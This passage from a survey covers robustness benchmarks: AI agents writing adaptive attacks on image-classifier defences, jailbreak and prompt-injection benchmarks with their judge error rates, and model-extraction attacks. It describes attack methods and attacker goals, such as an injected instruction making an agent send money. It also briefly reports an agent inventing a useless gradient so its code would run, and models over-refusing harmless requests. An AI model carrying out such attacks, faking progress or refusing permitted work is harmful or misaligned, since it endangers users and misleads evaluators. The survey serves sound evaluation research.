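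These errors matter for AUTO-ART's other function, a quick score meant to rank models about 30 times faster than AutoAttack. The score measures how far apart the classes lie in the network's internal features. With the printed figures, its rank correlation with robust accuracy is about 0.87 (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect agreement). Using the leaderboard's figures for the three named models lowers the correlation to 0.56. The original value holds if only the names are wrong, but a reader can't tell whether the error is in the names or the accuracies.

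### AutoAdvExBench: AI agents as attackers

Adaptive attacks are scarce because writing them takes an expert's time. AutoAdvExBench tests whether language-model agents that can run code and revise their own work can write them. The agent gets a defence's source code, a working version of the defended model, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It has to return altered versions of those images that stay within the budget. There are no limits on its methods, running time or number of attempts.

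Carlini and colleagues collected the defences by narrowing 612,495 papers down to 211 sufficiently different defences with public code. They could get only 46 of these to run. The others usually failed because their code depended on outdated libraries or lacked instructions. The 46 papers gave 51 implementations, because some contain several defences or have more than one implementation. For comparison, they added 24 defences from a self-study course, which are real defences rewritten to be short and easy to analyse.

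An attack counts as successful if robust accuracy falls below half of clean accuracy. This threshold is convenient, but it does not test whether the original claim was true. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has about 87% clean accuracy and 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, so it would narrowly avoid counting as broken. A slightly weaker network could count as broken even if its inventors had reported its accuracy honestly. Carlini and colleagues also warn that they may have used poor settings for some defences, so a successful attack does not settle whether the method works. They prefer to report the whole range of robust accuracies across the defences.

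The final conference version, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, July 2025), added newer models. The table combines its results with those from the March version.

| Attacker | Course defences broken (24) | Real-world defences broken (51) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

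The 13% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is uncertain, because the March paper reports six successes out of 51 in one place and nine in another. With either count, skill on the tidy course exercises is a poor guide to skill on real research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 were almost level on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences.

The agents worked through four stages: running the model correctly, making it differentiable, attacking it with a single FGSM step, and extending that to a many-step attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real-world defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Most of the defences it failed on were lost at the first stage, before any attack began. It failed on another nine at the second stage because they contained an operation for which it found no usable gradient. In one case it made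 up a gradient equal to the sum of the pixel values, which let the program run but did not help find adversarial examples. When gradients existed but pointed in useless directions, the agent never found a fix.

In the March tests, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, because the agents kept calling functions that this old version doesn't have. General-purpose coding agents, without the four-stage procedure, broke no defences. Giving the agent the defence's paper didn't help and sometimes made the results worse, probably because the agent got stuck before the description became relevant. Carlini published the logs of these attempts, sorted by defence and model, on the website *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, so others can check where each attempt went wrong.

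Some of the defences already had published attacks, which the language models may have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues think this made little difference in March 2025, since agents rarely succeeded and even giving them the attack paper didn't raise the success rate much. That argument weakens as agents improve. The July 2025 scores come from models that are now well behind the best, so current agents would probably break considerably more than 37%.

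### Can adaptive evaluation be standardised?

Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated now looks too strong, because an agent that breaks even a third of real defences is automating some of the work. The attacks in the March tests cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, or roughly $38 to $280 for all 75.

This suggests fixing the attacker instead of the attack. Every new defence would face the same agent with the same tools, spending limit and running time, and the agent would write a different attack for each one. Any two defences would then be attacked with comparable effort, which nobody can assume when different researchers each devise their own adaptive attack.

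Anyone could verify an agent's successful attack by checking that the altered images are within the budget and that the model misclassifies them, just as they would for an attack found by a person. RobustBench's "best known" column already accepts results on this basis, and agents could supply the outside evaluations that volunteers have been slow to provide.

An agent's failure is much harder to interpret. The defence may be robust, or its code may be too old or confusing for the agent. If a leaderboard had ranked defences by how well they resisted an agent in March 2025, all 16 of the TensorFlow 1 defences would have ranked highly. This would repeat the problem of obfuscated gradients, with the source code obstructing the attack instead. Requiring every submission to be a cleanly written model with a common interface, as in RobustBench's model zoo, would remove the first obstacle, where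 Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 20 of 51 defences. The better results on the course exercises suggest that this would help, although those are different defences and may have been easier anyway.

Publishing the agent would also bring back the original objection, since researchers could revise a defence until the agent failed. Keeping the same agent permanently would make scores comparable over time, but the agent would become easier to beat. Replacing it would mean testing the old defences again. Stored adversarial examples would remain valid after a replacement, because an image that fools a fixed, deterministic model will keep fooling it. A workable standard would therefore keep the best attack found on each model, retest every model whenever a stronger agent becomes available, and treat a failed attack as only provisional evidence of robustness.

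The same approach is spreading beyond image classifiers. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates attacks against defences that protect language-model agents from instructions hidden in the data they read. On one agent, five of the defences it tested had blocked nearly all of a fixed set of attacks, but the generated attacks got through four of the five.

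## Shared robustness tests for language models and agents

Researchers test language models mainly for two kinds of failure. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model produce content it should refuse to produce, such as help with a crime. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in data, such as an email, so that an agent reading it acts for the attacker. Agents here are language models that use tools such as a mailbox or a bank account. Shared tests exist for both failures, and one of them uses RobustBench's code for its leaderboard. But these tests lack several features that make image results comparable.

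### Why language models are harder to test

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that security problems for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those for image classifiers. The version published at ICML 2026 is subtitled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress".

The clearest difference from image benchmarks is that jailbreak tests have no natural perturbation budget. An image attack needs a limit on how much it changes the picture, because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog would prove nothing. A model should never give instructions for building a bomb, whatever the prompt, so researchers allow almost any prompt, and some also let the attacker retrain the model. It is still unclear which attacks should count, since a model that repeats harmful text from the prompt has revealed nothing new.

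Success is also harder to recognise, because deciding whether a page of text is harmful takes more judgement than checking whether a label is right. Benchmarks usually leave this decision to another language model, called a judge. Judges make mistakes, and attackers can fool them. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge may score almost perfectly and still let through the harmful answers that the judge misses.

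Searching for attacks is harder with text than with images because text is discrete. It changes by at least a word or part of a word at a time, which makes gradients a poor guide. Rando and colleagues report that people still found better attacks than programs did, so a failed automatic attack is even weaker evidence of robustness for text than for images.

Companies often update hosted models without saying so, so a researcher who repeats a test a month later may be testing a different model. The same problem affects attempts to copy a hosted model by querying it.

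One objection that Rando and colleagues discuss is that newer models are harder to attack. Davies (2025) gives some support for this in *State of Jailbreaks*. At the UK AI Security Institute, the time an expert needed to break a model rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months, but testers still broke every system. Rando and colleagues would call this progress against average attacks with little improvement in the worst case, and Davies's figures fit that description.

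Another objection is that small pixel changes were always a toy problem and researchers are now working on real security. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating a real danger is useful even when nobody can measure it precisely. But they recommend narrow, formally defined problems for scientific progress, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length. That limit would make results easier to compare, but real attackers could ignore it, just as they can ignore an ℓ∞ budget.

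### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

The first shared jailbreak tests dealt with the most avoidable differences between papers. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier work. It also found that the length of the model's answer, which papers had not standardised, could change the measured success of an attack by up to 30%.

HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, which are descriptions of things a model should not do. Of these, 400 use only text and 110 include an image. Researchers may tune their methods on 100 behaviours but not on the other 410. The main score is the attack success rate:

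attack success rate = number of test prompts that produce the behaviour / number of test prompts

The model always picks its most likely next token (a word or part of a word) and writes up to 512 tokens. A judge then decides whether the answer shows the behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues checked candidate judges on three awkward cases: answers that begin with a refusal and then comply, harmless paragraphs chosen at random, and harmful text about something else. Many judges from earlier papers failed. For copyright, HarmBench checks directly for copied text instead of using this kind of judge.

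*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) uses a smaller set of 100 harmful behaviours and pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic. The harmless requests help distinguish a safe model from one that refuses too much. Llama-2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), refused more than 60% of them, while Vicuna refused 9%.

JailbreakBench also stores the prompts, the model's responses, the judge's verdicts and the attack settings, which it calls artefacts. If a better judge is developed, researchers can therefore use it to reassess the same responses, even when the original model is no longer available.

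JailbreakBench and HarmBench scores still aren't interchangeable, because the benchmarks differ in their behaviours, judges and default answer length (150 tokens for JailbreakBench and 512 for HarmBench).

Chao and colleagues standardised the scoring but left the attacks open because they expected a good attack to depend on the defence. Their Llama-2 results show how much this choice matters, since three attacks succeeded on 0%, 3% and 0% of the behaviours and a fourth succeeded on 90%. Reporting only the average, about 23%, would hide the model's weakness to the fourth attack, as averaging also does with image attacks.

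### How judge errors change the score

Suppose a researcher makes 100 attempts to jailbreak a model and 10 succeed. The judge detects all 10, but its false-positive rate is 5%, so it also counts an average of 4.5 of the 90 failures as successes. The measured success rate is therefore 14.5% on average, instead of 10%. If every attempt had failed, the measured rate would still have averaged 5%.

For a true success rate s, a false-positive rate f and a miss rate m, the average result is:

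reported success rate = s × (1 − m) + (1 − s) × f

Chao and colleagues compared the verdicts of six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 examples. The last column below gives the result of applying the formula to the judges' error rates, assuming a true success rate of 10%.

| Judge | False positives | Misses | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching fixed phrases | 64.2% | 9.1% | 66.9% |
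| HarmBench's judge | 26.8% | 12.7% | 32.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 13.2% | 10.9% | 20.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 11.6% | 5.5% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4 | 10.0% | 9.1% | 18.1% |
| Llama Guard | 9.0% | 60.9% | 12.0% |

The false-positive rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because 100 of the examples were harmless texts that resembled harmful ones. Llama Guard comes closest to 10% only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out. At a true success rate of 60%, it would give about 27%. Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B for JailbreakBench because its labels matched the experts' most often and because its weights are public, so it can't change without notice as GPT-4 can.

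An image classifier's accuracy under attack is a bound on its robustness because each successful attack shows a real weakness. When a judge scores attacks on a language model, the reported success rate is not a bound in either direction unless someone checks the successes, because the judge's false positives can make it too high and a weak attack can make it too low.

### AgentDojo

Agent tests can often avoid using a model as judge, because an agent's actions leave a record. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has simulated office, Slack, travel and banking environments, with 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Combining each task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases. Code checks the final state of the environment to see, for example, whether the payment went through. The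 benchmark doesn't use a model as judge, partly because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

AgentDojo reports three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes without an attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

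These scores have to be read together because an agent can resist an attack by being incompetent. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to attack, probably because weaker models failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to do it.

Excessive caution can have the same effect. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports an attack success rate of zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default instructions, but in the logs the model often put off financial actions when details were missing. The researchers then told it to act without asking for clarification, which made the test more informative about injections but also changed the agent they were testing.

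### Suites and scores in use in 2026

AgentDojo is still a common test for agents. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses it to compare 13 models from six providers. *StepGuard* (2026) combines it with two other suites, including AgentHarm, which tests whether agents refuse openly malicious tasks.

However, papers that use the same benchmark may not run the same cases or score them the same way. According to *SecOPD* (2026), version 1.2.1 of AgentDojo has 949 security cases. All the growth since the first version is in the office suite, which went from 240 cases to 560, or from 38% of the total to 59%. An attack that succeeds in 10% of office cases and 40% of the others would have an overall success rate of 28.6% in the first version and 22.3% in version 1.2.1, with no change in the agent. *Render Before Reading* uses only 130 cases for its fixed attacks. It also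 reports a relaxed score that counts attempts at the harmful action, even if the agent gets the details wrong.

*AgentDyn* (2026) has more open-ended tasks, in which the data may contain instructions that the agent ought to follow. Nearly all the defences that had been almost perfect on earlier tests struggled on it. A defence that blocks every instruction in an email appears excellent if the user's task doesn't depend on one, but fails if it does. *MetaPI* (2026) widens coverage differently, by building prompt injection benchmarks from ordinary agent benchmarks.

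In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models for the industry consortium MLCommons. They sent the models 264 harmful requests, first unchanged and then rewritten as jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that they call the resilience gap. Three models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. These models may have detected the jailbreaks or failed to interpret the rewritten requests, or the judge that rated the answers may have misclassified them.

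The previous version of the benchmark found a gap of 19.8 points for text models. Maple and colleagues warn that the difference between the two versions' results is not evidence of safer models, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. The test also lost two of its ten planned models when the company hosting them changed its offering.

The judge is the benchmark's weakest part. On a set of answers labelled by people, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because a judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers would report at least that share as unsafe even for a perfectly safe model, and the reported share is 18.65%. The labelled answers were probably harder to judge than the benchmark's typical answer, so nobody can use the published error rates to correct the scores. Maple and colleagues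 advise against treating the percentages as precise. They also grade each model relative to a reference model, which helps if the judge makes similar errors on every model, but they acknowledge that it may not.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to break a model. The team tested four hosted models in July 2026 on 360 requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. They call an attack universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains. A model's score is the average cost of finding a universal attack by random search. The score was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one, if it existed, would cost more than $14,000.

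Timm and colleagues checked their automatic scoring against 600 human labels. It had a false positive rate of 2.3% but missed 23.6% of real successes. An attack had to score 75% to count as universal. If the error rates were the same for every attack, one that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail to qualify, and an attack would have to work on about 98% to reach 75% on average. The count of universal attacks is therefore probably too low, but scoring errors are unlikely to explain a cost difference of more than a hundredfold.

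The cost also depends on the attacker. An expert selected 500 attacks, of which 385 were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 63 of 1,000 random attacks. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

### Comparison with image classification

The table compares the main parts of an image benchmark with what exists for language models and agents.

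| Image classification | Language models and agents | Working counterpart? |
|---|---|---|
| Common test images | Sets of harmful behaviours and agent tasks | Yes, although there are several competing sets |
| Clean accuracy | Refusals of harmless requests, tasks completed without an attack | Yes |
| Model zoo and stored adversarial examples | Open-weight models, stored prompts and responses | Yes, but hosted models can change or disappear |
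| Comparing the label with the correct one | Code that checks an agent's actions, judges for text | Yes for many agent tasks, only roughly for text |
| Norm and perturbation budget | Limits on queries or spending | Only for effort, with no agreed limit on content |
| AutoAttack | Fixed prompt collections, automatic attack generators | No |

The most serious gap is the lack of a standard attack. Fixed prompts are a poor substitute for AutoAttack because a developer can train a model to refuse them. To prevent this, MLCommons lets only authorised reviewers see its attacks, which makes the scores harder to game but stops most outsiders from reproducing them. JailbreakBench publishes everything, so its scores are easier to reproduce but also easier to game.

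In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences using attacks adapted to each one. The attacks overcame all 12, with success rates above 90% for most of them. The researchers had to follow each defence's own test procedure because there was no common procedure, and they warn that their figures may not be comparable across defences. They also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that none merely exploited the scoring.

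*AutoDojo* comes closest to a standard attack for agents. It runs the same automatic procedure against every defence, with a small, fixed number of attempts, and uses only information an outsider could observe. One defence that blocked all the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini let through 28.0% of the attacks *AutoDojo* generated.

But AutoDojo uses a language model to write its attacks. As with AI agents that attack image defences, a better model may write better attacks, and older defences would then need retesting. Results also depend on the tasks, because attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the choice of action open, for example by asking the agent to do whatever a message said. The same defence would therefore score differently on two test suites with different shares of such requests, even against the same attacker.

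## What counts as a stolen model, and which extraction attacks can be compared

A substitute model can be a better or worse copy of its target, unlike an adversarial example, which either fools a classifier or doesn't. To compare two extraction attacks, researchers have to agree on what makes a copy good and check that both attackers started with similar knowledge.

### Three goals of extraction

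Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish three goals:

- Task accuracy. The substitute gives correct answers on the kind of input the target is meant for. It doesn't have to repeat the target's mistakes, so this is the easiest goal.
- Fidelity. The substitute gives the same answers as the target on a chosen range of inputs, including the wrong answers.
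- Functional equivalence. The substitute gives the same output as the target on every possible input. This is the hardest goal.

A thief who wants a free classifier mainly needs the copy to be accurate on the task, but an attacker who wants to prepare adversarial examples on the copy and use them against the target needs fidelity to the target.

A functionally equivalent copy can have different weights from the original. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's bias and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so an attacker who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell the two versions apart.

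Attackers reach functional equivalence by calculating the network's weights instead of training a copy. They search for inputs at which a single ReLU neuron switches on or off. The difference between the network's linear behaviour on either side of the switch reveals the neuron's weights, apart from their sign and scale. Jagielski and colleagues did this for networks with one hidden layer, using logits with 64-bit precision.

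Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, describe how attacks have since been extended to networks with any number of hidden layers, targets that return only a label, and convolutional networks. Their attack also recovers the layout of the convolutional layers, which earlier attackers had to know in advance. Some targets are still small. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports label-only experiments on fully connected networks and on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, point out that depth also hinders label-only attacks, because some neurons are almost always on and catching one as it switches becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks.

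Jagielski and colleagues constructed two-layer networks that resist any such attack. A network of this kind with 3k neurons takes on the order of pᵏ queries to extract, where p is the number of values an input can take. With 30 neurons and ordinary 8-bit pixels, that is 256¹⁰, or about 10²⁴ queries. They also proved that checking whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even with both sets of weights. A benchmark therefore has no general way to confirm functional equivalence, and a perfect score on test images would not prove it.

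### Accuracy, fidelity and transferability

Most research on copying image classifiers pursues the two easier goals. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers that do this by training a substitute, and they describe three measures of success. Let f be the target, f̂ the substitute, and xᵢ one of n test images with correct label yᵢ. Then:

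accuracy = (1/n) × the number of i for which f̂(xᵢ) = yᵢ

fidelity = (1/n) × the number of i for which f̂(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)

The third measure, transferability, starts from m adversarial examples x′ᵢ that fool the substitute:

transferability = (1/m) × the number of i for which f(x′ᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)

(The formula in the paper compares f(x′ᵢ) with itself, which must be a misprint.)

Accuracy is a poor guide to fidelity. Suppose the target and the substitute each classify 90 of 100 images correctly. If their mistakes fall on different images, they disagree on 20 images and fidelity is 80%. If they give the same wrong labels to the same ten images, fidelity is 100%. If they fail on the same ten images but always choose different wrong labels, it is 90%. In general, for two models with accuracies a and b, fidelity lies between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|.

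A substitute can be more accurate than its target and still be an imperfect copy. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) copied a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 93.61% accurate, and one substitute reached 96.67% accuracy but only 93.50% fidelity. Of the target's 639 mistakes on the 10,000 test images, the substitute repeated 135, gave the correct label for 452 and chose a different wrong label for 52. The substitute had the advantage of being pretrained on ImageNet, while the target was trained from scratch.

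Fidelity also depends on the test inputs. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies of one target on the same answers, changing only the random choices in training. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, on which the models were about 90% accurate. The copies agreed on 93.4% of the test images, 67.1% of a set of adversarial examples and 60.2% of images made of random noise. They conclude that even an attacker with the target's exact training data could not exceed about 93.4% fidelity on the test set. This limit applies to training a substitute in this way, and calculating the weights directly avoids it.

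An attacker who measures fidelity on their own data can overestimate or underestimate it. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, one substitute trained on computer-generated images matched its target on 97.50% of other generated images, but on only 74.00% of the real CIFAR-10 test images. With CINIC-10, a harder collection of photographs in the same ten classes, agreement was 83.48% on the attacker's data and 91.76% on the CIFAR-10 test set.

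Published transferability scores are not comparable. Oliynyk and colleagues collected the settings of twelve papers. Most made their adversarial examples with FGSM or PGD, but the largest perturbation they allowed ranged from 0.01 to 0.9. Larger perturbations are more likely to fool any model, so they raise the score even if the copy is no better. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same plain grey, and two of the twelve papers allowed at least that much. *Attackers Can Do Better* used DeepFool, which makes very small changes, and measured transferability between 0% and 16%. The researchers suspect that the perturbations were too small to transfer to the target.

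### Twenty-four kinds of attacker

Two attacks with the same fidelity may still have been very unequal tasks. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that a comparison is fair only if both attackers have the same knowledge, and they sort attacks by three things:

- Data. Original data comes from the same distribution as the target's training data. Problem-domain data shows the same kind of content but has a different distribution, and non-problem-domain data is unrelated. A data-free attacker trains the substitute without any real data.
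- Outputs. The target returns only a label, or a probability for each class, or explanations and gradients that show which parts of the image influenced the answer.
- Architecture. The substitute has either the same architecture as the target or a different one.

This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 cells. The grid leaves out the query budget and the measures of success because researchers can make those comparable by reporting more numbers, whereas changing what the attacker knows can require a different method.

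The largest cell covers unrelated data, labels only and different architectures. It holds at most 11 of the 47 papers (23%), and two of those don't make the architecture clear. A quarter of the cells are empty, and more than half contain three papers or fewer. Most of the empty cells are for targets that return explanations or gradients. Problem-domain data is also rare, although Oliynyk and colleagues think it may be the most realistic case for images, since photographs of most things are easy to find.

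Two results in the same cell may still not be comparable, because the papers may attack different models. CIFAR-10 appears in 38 of the 47 papers, but ResNet-34, the most common target architecture, appears in only 20. Six papers don't fully describe the target model, and four don't give the substitute's architecture for every dataset.

The largest gap in reporting is whether models were pre-trained, meaning that their training started from weights already trained on another dataset. Only 7 papers report this for the target, and 18 for the substitute. Oliynyk and colleagues regard access to pre-trained models as part of the attacker's knowledge, but they lacked the information to include it in the grid.

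Pre-training the target model can make a large difference to fidelity, even between attacks that belong in the same cell. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, a small substitute network trained from scratch on 45,000 generated images reached 68.34% fidelity against a ResNet-34 that was also trained from scratch. The same kind of substitute reached 51.01% against a pre-trained ResNet-34.

The rule against comparing across cells is also stricter than it needs to be. An attacker who has less knowledge, sends fewer queries and still gets higher fidelity on the same target clearly has the better attack. The rule is right when each attacker has a different advantage. If one has the original images but sees only labels, and another has unrelated images but sees probabilities, it isn't clear which has the harder task.

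### Hard cases for the data categories

Suppose a researcher splits a dataset in two, trains the target on one half and gives the other half to the attacker. Surveys disagree on how to classify this experiment. Some papers, including the survey by Oliynyk and colleagues, call the attacker's half original data because it has the same distribution as the target's half. Others reserve that term for the exact images the target was trained on and call the attacker's half problem-domain data. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) likewise puts data from "the same or similar distribution" under problem-domain attacks.

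Data described as unrelated to a model's task often includes some related examples. A large general photo collection used to copy an animal classifier will probably contain some animals. Some researchers remove the overlapping classes, while others keep them and report the size of the overlap. Oliynyk and colleagues count both as non-problem-domain data, because more than half of the images were unrelated in every paper they reviewed. The related images may still account for much of the attack's success.

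The term "data-free" causes the most trouble. Early data-free attacks trained an image generator from scratch, using the target's outputs as feedback. The generator produced only noise at first, which wasted thousands of queries. Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, avoid this by searching for useful images with Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, their substitute matched the target's predictions on 52.1% of images after 2,000 queries. They report outperforming attacks whose generators start from noise by more than 16%.

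Thesia and Suthar call their Stable Diffusion attack data-free because the attacker has neither the target's training data nor similar images. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) also uses the term for an attack with Stable Diffusion images. In both cases, the attacker benefits indirectly from the vast number of real pictures used to train Stable Diffusion. Oliynyk and colleagues accept the term as long as no real images are used to train the substitute. They acknowledge the opposing argument that an attacker who trains a generator on unrelated photographs needs the same data as one who sends those photographs to the target directly.

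Their rule is easy to apply, but it puts attackers with a powerful pretrained generator in the same cell as attackers who start with nothing. The advantage reported for DiMEx may therefore come as much from Stable Diffusion's training as from the new search method.

DiMEx is also hard to classify by the type of output the target returns. Its search looks for images on which the target's probabilities are most evenly spread, but according to the description of the experiments, the target returns only a label. With only a label, the measure of spread is always zero and can't guide the search.

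### Query budgets and queries needed

The query budget is an outside limit on how many queries an attack can make, which may come from the provider's rules, the cost or the risk of detection. The number of queries needed is how many the attack takes to reach a given result. Papers often use the two terms interchangeably. Oliynyk and colleagues could record only the largest number of queries reported in each paper, which may be far more than the attack needed.

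One series of substitute models in *Attackers Can Do Better* reached 82.50% fidelity after 1,000 queries, 88.54% after 5,000, 91.01% after 10,000 and 93.40% after 45,000, the largest budget. An attacker who wanted 90% would have needed between 5,000 and 10,000 queries.

The published query count can also be too low. The attackers in that study chose their training settings by checking results on another 5,000 images, which the budgets leave out. If the target labelled those images for the attacker, an attack with a stated budget of 1,000 queries actually used 6,000.

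Oliynyk and colleagues divide the number of queries by the size of the target's training set, because the raw number doesn't reflect how hard the target's task is. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 10,000 queries come to 0.2 per image and 20 million come to 400. Most attacks with real images use at most one query per training image, while data-free attacks that send millions of queries use at least 100.

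An earlier survey, *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), proposed dividing the number of queries by the number of weights in the target instead. This can make an attack look efficient because the target is unnecessarily large. Two CIFAR-10 targets in *Attackers Can Do Better* perform the same task with about 5 million and 21 million weights. The same 45,000 queries would seem about four times as efficient against the larger one. Dividing by the number of training images avoids this problem, but it treats a CIFAR-10 thumbnail and a large photograph as equally informative.

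Real query limits may be much lower than the query budgets in most papers. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of practitioners by Grosse and colleagues, in which most models were not open to outside queries and some allowed fewer than 100 or 1,000. Unlimited access was the second most common answer, so attacks with millions of queries are sometimes realistic. However, a provider that watches for suspicious behaviour could cut them off early.

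### The attacker's data and the choice of queries

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that the attacker's data usually matters more than the method of choosing queries, to which many papers attribute their results. They let an attacker query only a random part of the target's own training data, without its labels. They ran this test on CIFAR-10 and on MNLI, a language task about whether one sentence follows from another.

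| | CIFAR-10 accuracy | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute with 10% of the training data | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| Substitute with 50% of the training data | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| Target | 95.54% | 83.64% |

The researchers then let the attacker add queries from other sources, such as random noise and unrelated images. On CIFAR-10, this improved the substitute by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the training data, but by no more than 1.4% for an attacker with half of it.

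They also changed the target so that it gave consistent but false answers whenever it had low confidence. The attacker then learned nothing useful from most unrelated inputs, and the stolen model's accuracy fell close to or below what the attacker could have achieved with their own data. The effect was weaker on MNLI for queries made from Wikipedia text, which resembles the real data. Unrelated queries evidently help only if the target's answers to them reveal something about how it handles relevant inputs.

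When the attacker had enough relevant data, substitutes trained on the target's probabilities, on its labels alone and on the true labels were almost equally accurate, so the target did little more than supply labels. But probabilities helped attackers with little data. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set plus random noise, the substitute's accuracy was 26.43% with labels and 47.24% with probabilities.

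If the target is only a labelling service, the attacker could pay someone else for labels. Shafran and colleagues estimate that labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost up to $2,400, or four cents each. A data-free attack with 20 million queries would be cheaper only if each query cost less than $0.00012. They also calculate that an attacker with 3,000 relevant images could pay up to 80 cents per query and still break even. The 80-cent figure is too high because the substitute would be much less accurate than the target, and commercial labels for the same 3,000 images would cost $120.

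An earlier experiment by Jagielski and colleagues fits the argument. Their target model was trained on a billion Instagram images, and the attacker had the ImageNet training images. The researchers measured how often the correct label was among a model's five highest-scoring ones. With all the ImageNet images, the larger of their two substitute models scored 94.26% when trained on the target's outputs and 93.70% when trained on ImageNet's own labels. With a tenth of the images, it scored 84.81% and 83.50%. Using the target's outputs therefore added about 0.6 and 1.3 points, and the rest of the accuracy came from the attacker's images.

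Many earlier rankings are less reliable because an attack may have scored higher just from the attacker having better data. This can happen even between attacks in the same cell, since the grid doesn't record how much data the attacker has. On CIFAR-10, going from 10% to 50% of the original data raised accuracy by almost 13 points.

The same advantage may not show up in the number of queries. Jagielski and colleagues used only 250 queries, or 0.005 per training image, to copy a CIFAR-10 model, and the copy reached 87.98% accuracy. But they also had all 50,000 training images without their labels, and used a training method called MixMatch to learn from those images as well as the 250 answers. Ordinary training on the same answers reached 53.35%, so the training method can matter a great deal even if the choice of queries does not.

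Rankings of attacks that used the same images and training method are still informative. The findings of Shafran and colleagues also apply more to accuracy than to fidelity. True labels are a good substitute for the target's answers if the attacker wants a good classifier, but a copy can't learn the target's mistakes from them.

### What makes an attack stronger

*Attackers Can Do Better* compares several of these factors under the same conditions. The researchers trained three CIFAR-10 targets and attacked each in 180 ways, combining three substitute architectures, three sources of images, five query budgets and four ways of choosing queries. Each target returned only a label. The table shows fidelity for one target, a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, and one type of substitute, a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet.

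| Attacker's images | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (original) | 82.50% | 91.01% | 93.40% |
| CINIC-10 (problem domain) | 71.49% | 84.69% | 89.64% |
| Generated (data-free) | 66.32% | 73.40% | 77.28% |
| Generated, chosen by active learning | 68.24% | 78.55% | Not applicable |

Active learning selects the images that should be most useful for training the substitute. With 45,000 queries, the attacker uses every image, so there is nothing to select. At 10,000 queries, active learning raised fidelity by about 5 points, while using original images instead of generated ones raised it by almost 18. These separate experiments support Shafran and colleagues, although a gain of 5 points is still worth having. With smaller budgets, active learning sometimes made the substitute worse.

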